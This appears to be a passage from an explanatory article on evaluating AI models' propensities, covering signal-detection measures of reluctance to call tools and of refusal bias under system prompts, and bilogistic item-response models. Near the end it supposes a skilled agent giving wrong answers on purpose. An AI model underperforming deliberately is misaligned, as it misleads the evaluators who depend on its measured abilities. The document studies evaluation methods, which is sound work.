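For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of yes answers at each level of evidence. They used the curve's slope as the model's sensitivity and the point where the curve crosses one half as the criterion. Sensitivity generally rose with size within a model family, as a capability should, and it agreed with sensitivity on three of four other benchmarks. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could estimate well, 18 were reluctant to act. Size did not determine the criterion, since two releases of the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10.

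Some of this reluctance was only a preference for the word "No". Dong and colleagues checked for this by reversing the question so that "No" meant acting, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake. A preference for "No" raises the criterion under the first wording and lowers it under the second, while real reluctance to act raises both. If the two criteria are +3.5 and −2.5, their average, +0.5, is the threshold for acting, and half their difference, 3, is the preference for "No". Four of the 16 models tested this way had results like these, and the other 12 remained reluctant to act.

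The criterion did not carry over well to other tests. Across 18 models, its correlation with the criterion on When2Call was −0.01. On another benchmark the correlation was +0.51, but that result depended on three models. For nine of the 21 models, the criterion is an extrapolation because the share of yes answers never reached one half. A model's reluctance to act on questions about humidifiers is therefore a preference under those conditions and a poor guide to how often it will call a tool at work.

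Dong and colleagues have stronger evidence that criterion and sensitivity can change independently. They altered the internal activity of four models to make the models answer yes more readily, then trained the original models to imitate the altered copies. The trained models acted more readily, with no significant change in sensitivity, and the shift carried over to six other benchmarks. Balanced accuracy rose where a model had been too reluctant to act, and mostly held steady or fell where it had been too ready.

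Prompts also seem to affect mainly the criterion. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, treated a refusal as a yes and an unsafe request as the signal. They gave 13 models the same requests under eight kinds of system prompt. The criterion averaged 0.30 under prompts that stressed refusing and 0.55 under prompts that stressed answering, and it was higher under the latter in all 13 models. Sensitivity changed less, and its changes were less consistent.

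At their average d′ of about 2.4, that difference in criterion would raise the refusal rate from 74% to 81% for unsafe requests and from 4% to 7% for safe ones. An evaluator who counted only refusals of unsafe requests might conclude that the prompt had made the model better at recognising danger.

The study has less evidence on its newest models, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which received only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the others. Small samples are more likely to produce a rate of exactly 0 or 1, which has no finite z-value. Gupta and Tanwisuth use a standard correction, which adds half to each count and one to each total. With this correction, a model that makes no mistakes gets a d′ of 3.4 on ten requests of each kind and 5.2 on a hundred of each. Their analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even when the request is unsafe.

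### When the assumptions fail

Separating bias from sensitivity requires that changing bias leave sensitivity unchanged, which is only roughly true of language models. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that attempts to change models' response bias also changed sensitivity (d′) by 0.14 on average, and reliably so in 28 of 72 comparisons. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers had room to shift in every condition, the criterion, which measures bias, shifted reliably in all 14, and d′ did so in only three.

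The assumption of equal spreads fits the data less well. If it held, plotting z(H) against z(FA) at different thresholds would give a line with a slope of 1. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three models on factual questions over 168,000 trials and found slopes well below 1, some as low as 0.52. Raising the temperature changed both sensitivity and the threshold, so an evaluator can't use temperature to move the threshold without also changing sensitivity.

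With unequal spreads, a model can seem to gain sensitivity just by adopting a stricter threshold. Suppose its hit and false-alarm rates follow z(H) = 1.2 + 0.6 z(FA). When the false-alarm rate is 0.50, the hit rate is 0.88 and d′ is 1.2. With a stricter threshold, the false-alarm rate might fall to 0.07 and the hit rate to 0.62, which raises d′ to 1.8.

To avoid this, an evaluator can measure the model at many thresholds and plot the hit rate against the false-alarm rate. The area under this curve (AUROC) is the chance that a randomly chosen duplicate gives more evidence of being a duplicate than a randomly chosen ordinary receipt does. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. When the spreads are equal, AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), so it is 0.78 for both the lenient and strict models, the same as their score on pairs.

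### When both too much and too little cause failure

Exam designers use item response theory, which gives each question its own difficulty. In the two-parameter version, the probability of success is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x)

Here θ is the agent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, the ability at which the chance of success is 50%. The discrimination, a, is how steeply the chance of success rises with ability around that point. An agent whose ability is one unit above an item's difficulty succeeds 73% of the time if a is 1, and 88% if a is 2.

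In this model, more ability never lowers success. But a propensity can cause failure in both directions. An agent that answers staff questions from company documents may be so ready to answer that it makes things up, or so reluctant that it withholds what the documents plainly state. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each item a band of propensities, from b_l to b_u, within which the agent is likely to succeed. Their bilogistic model multiplies a curve that rises at the lower edge by one that falls at the upper edge:

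P = σ(a′(θ − b_l)) × σ(a′(b_u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

In this formula, θ is the agent's propensity, r is half the width of the band, and a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1 is an adjusted slope.

The division and the adjusted slope correct a problem with narrow bands. With a slope of 1 and neither correction, an agent in the middle of a band one unit wide would succeed only 39% of the time, because neither curve is near its maximum there. The division raises this to 100%, but on its own it would also raise success at the edges to 94%. The adjusted slope prevents this by making the curves steeper when the band is narrow. When a is 1, the two corrections together keep success at either edge between 50% and 57% for a band of any width. If one edge goes to infinity, the formula becomes the ordinary two-parameter model.

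For a band from −2 to 4, a slope of 1 and a propensity of −1.5, the calculation is:

1. Half the width is 3, so a′ = 1 + e^(1/3) − 1 = 1.396.
2. The rising curve gives σ(1.396 × 0.5) = 0.668.
3. The falling curve gives σ(1.396 × 5.5) = 0.9995.
4. The divisor is σ(1.396 × 3)² = 0.970.
5. The probability of success is 0.668 × 0.9995 / 0.970 = 0.69.

A propensity of 3.5 also gives 0.69, because it is as far from the middle of the band. One item therefore can't show whether an agent has too much of a propensity or too little. A second item with a band from −3 to 1 would distinguish the two cases, since the formula predicts 98% success for a propensity of −1.5 and 2% for 3.5. The evaluator uses many items with different bands and chooses the value of θ that makes the observed successes and failures most probable.

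### Twelve models and seven graded prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tried the method on four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and ultracrepidarianism (giving opinions on matters one knows nothing about). They kept the items easy so that a failure would reflect the model's propensity and not a lack of ability. One item offers a researcher a guaranteed $500, a guaranteed $400, or a 75.2% chance of $515. The correct answer is the guaranteed $500, and the band runs from −1 to 3, so only an agent strongly drawn to risk should get it wrong.

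Twelve models answered the items with no system prompt and with seven system prompts that told them to adopt different levels of a propensity, from −3 to +3. In 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity, the measured level had a correlation of at least 0.9 with the level in the prompt. For introversion, the correlation was that high in only four models, the fewest of any propensity. One Nemotron model had a measured introversion level of +2.74 when the prompt specified −3.

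High correlations show that the models followed graded instructions, which is itself a skill, but not that the method correctly measures a model's ordinary propensity. One result suggests that it may not. Without a system prompt, Llama 3.2 had a measured risk aversion of −2.79, lower than under any of the seven prompts. Even the prompt that demanded an unconditional preference for the biggest possible gain produced −0.27.

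The researchers also tested whether propensities help to predict success on six existing benchmarks, including law-school and civil-service exams. For each model, a classifier predicted which items the model would get right. One version used ratings of 18 abilities that each item demands, and another added ratings of the propensities it demands. AUROC here is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen item the model got right higher than one the model got wrong.

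| Items to predict | Change in AUROC from adding propensities | p-value | Models with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items from familiar benchmarks | +0.0015 | 0.38 | 8 of 12 |
| Items from an unseen benchmark | +0.0190 | 0.0068 | 10 of 12 |

A gain of 0.019 means the classifier puts 19 more pairs in the right order out of every 1,000. The improvement is small, but it comes on unfamiliar tasks, where developers most need predictions. Another test used 360 questions, half of which the accompanying text did not answer. Adding the rating for ultracrepidarianism raised AUROC by a similar amount, whether the prompt encouraged the models to overreach, to hold back or neither.

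The p-value treats the twelve models as independent, but they all took the same six benchmarks, so it provides little evidence about whether the gain would recur on a seventh. The added ratings describe the items, not the models, so the gain shows that knowing which propensities an item demands helps predict which items a model will fail. A stronger test would measure a model's risk aversion on one set of items and use that number to predict its mistakes on another.

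### How far to trust the bands

A language model sets the bands by reading each item alongside a rubric that describes the seven levels of the propensity. The battery that Romero and colleagues released in October 2026 gives some idea of how reliable such bands are. It extends the method from four propensities to 28, with a rubric for each and a total of 8,376 items. GPT-4o wrote each item to separate two neighbouring levels, such as −2 and −1, and recorded its intended band. GPT-5.1 then set a band for the finished item without seeing GPT-4o's.

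The two bands matched exactly for 30.5% of items, and both edges were within one level for 83.2%. A one-level difference can still matter a great deal, since moving the lower edge from −2 to −1 in the worked example cuts predicted success from 0.69 to 0.34. Agreement also depended on the propensity, with exact matches for 62.1% of cooperativeness items and 6.2% of psychopathy items.

Some of these disagreements were systematic, so they would not cancel out over many items the way random ones largely would. When the intended band ended at 0, GPT-5.1 tended to extend it past 0, and it matched fewer than 9% of such bands exactly. Consistent errors like this could shift the estimates for every model in the same direction.

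Even perfect agreement would not show that the bands are right, because both models worked from the same rubric and could share a mistake. Romero and colleagues say the bands have no ground truth, and they did not estimate the propensity of any AI system. For now, the battery provides common definitions, rubrics for rating existing benchmarks, and items for a quick first profile. Researchers still have to find out whether the profiles predict anything.

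Each item also assumes that one preference is correct. That is easy to accept when the choice is between a guaranteed $500 and a gamble worth $387 on average, but harder for propensities such as altruism or respect for tradition, where the right amount depends on whose goals count. An agent that gives up some of its own output to help a colleague will fail an item whose stated goal is to maximise that output. The estimate therefore measures how far an agent departs from the goal written into the items, whereas a choice share can be calculated without deciding which choice is correct.

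The bilogistic model also wastes information by using only whether an answer was right. It counts picking the gamble and picking the guaranteed $400 over the guaranteed $500 equally as failures, although the first suggests a taste for risk and the second can only be a mistake. Recording which wrong answer the agent gave would help separate a propensity from random error, which can look like a preference here as in free choices.

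### What each method has to assume

| Method | Main assumptions | How to check them |
|---|---|---|
| Signal detection | The answer key is right, and the evidence follows normal curves with equal spreads | Measure the model at several thresholds |
| Bilogistic model | The bands are right, the items are too easy for ability to matter, and one number describes the propensity in every context | Predict the model's answers to new items in new contexts |
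| Assigned options | Assigning an option changes nothing else, and the agent complies and tries | Record compliance, and assign options the agent would have chosen anyway |

The direct experiment also relies on assumptions, but most of them concern what happened in the runs, and the evaluator can check many of them in the logs. Signal detection and the bilogistic model overcome the limits on inferring aims and abilities from behaviour only by adding assumptions about the shape of a curve or the position of a band, which nobody can observe directly. If a skilled agent gave wrong answers on purpose, signal detection would produce a low estimate of sensitivity, and the bilogistic model might produce an extreme estimate of propensity.

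The methods also measure different abilities. In the calculator example, d′ measures how well a model can tell when it needs the tool, while success when assigned, q_i, measures how often it gets the right answer with the tool. A model could have a high d′ and still enter every sum incorrectly.

An evaluator who has old answers from twenty models, only two of which are still available, can run the direct experiment on those two to check whether the estimates from their answers were close. If a model with an estimated criterion of +0.9 uses the tool readily in free runs, the evaluator should not rely on the estimates for the other eighteen.
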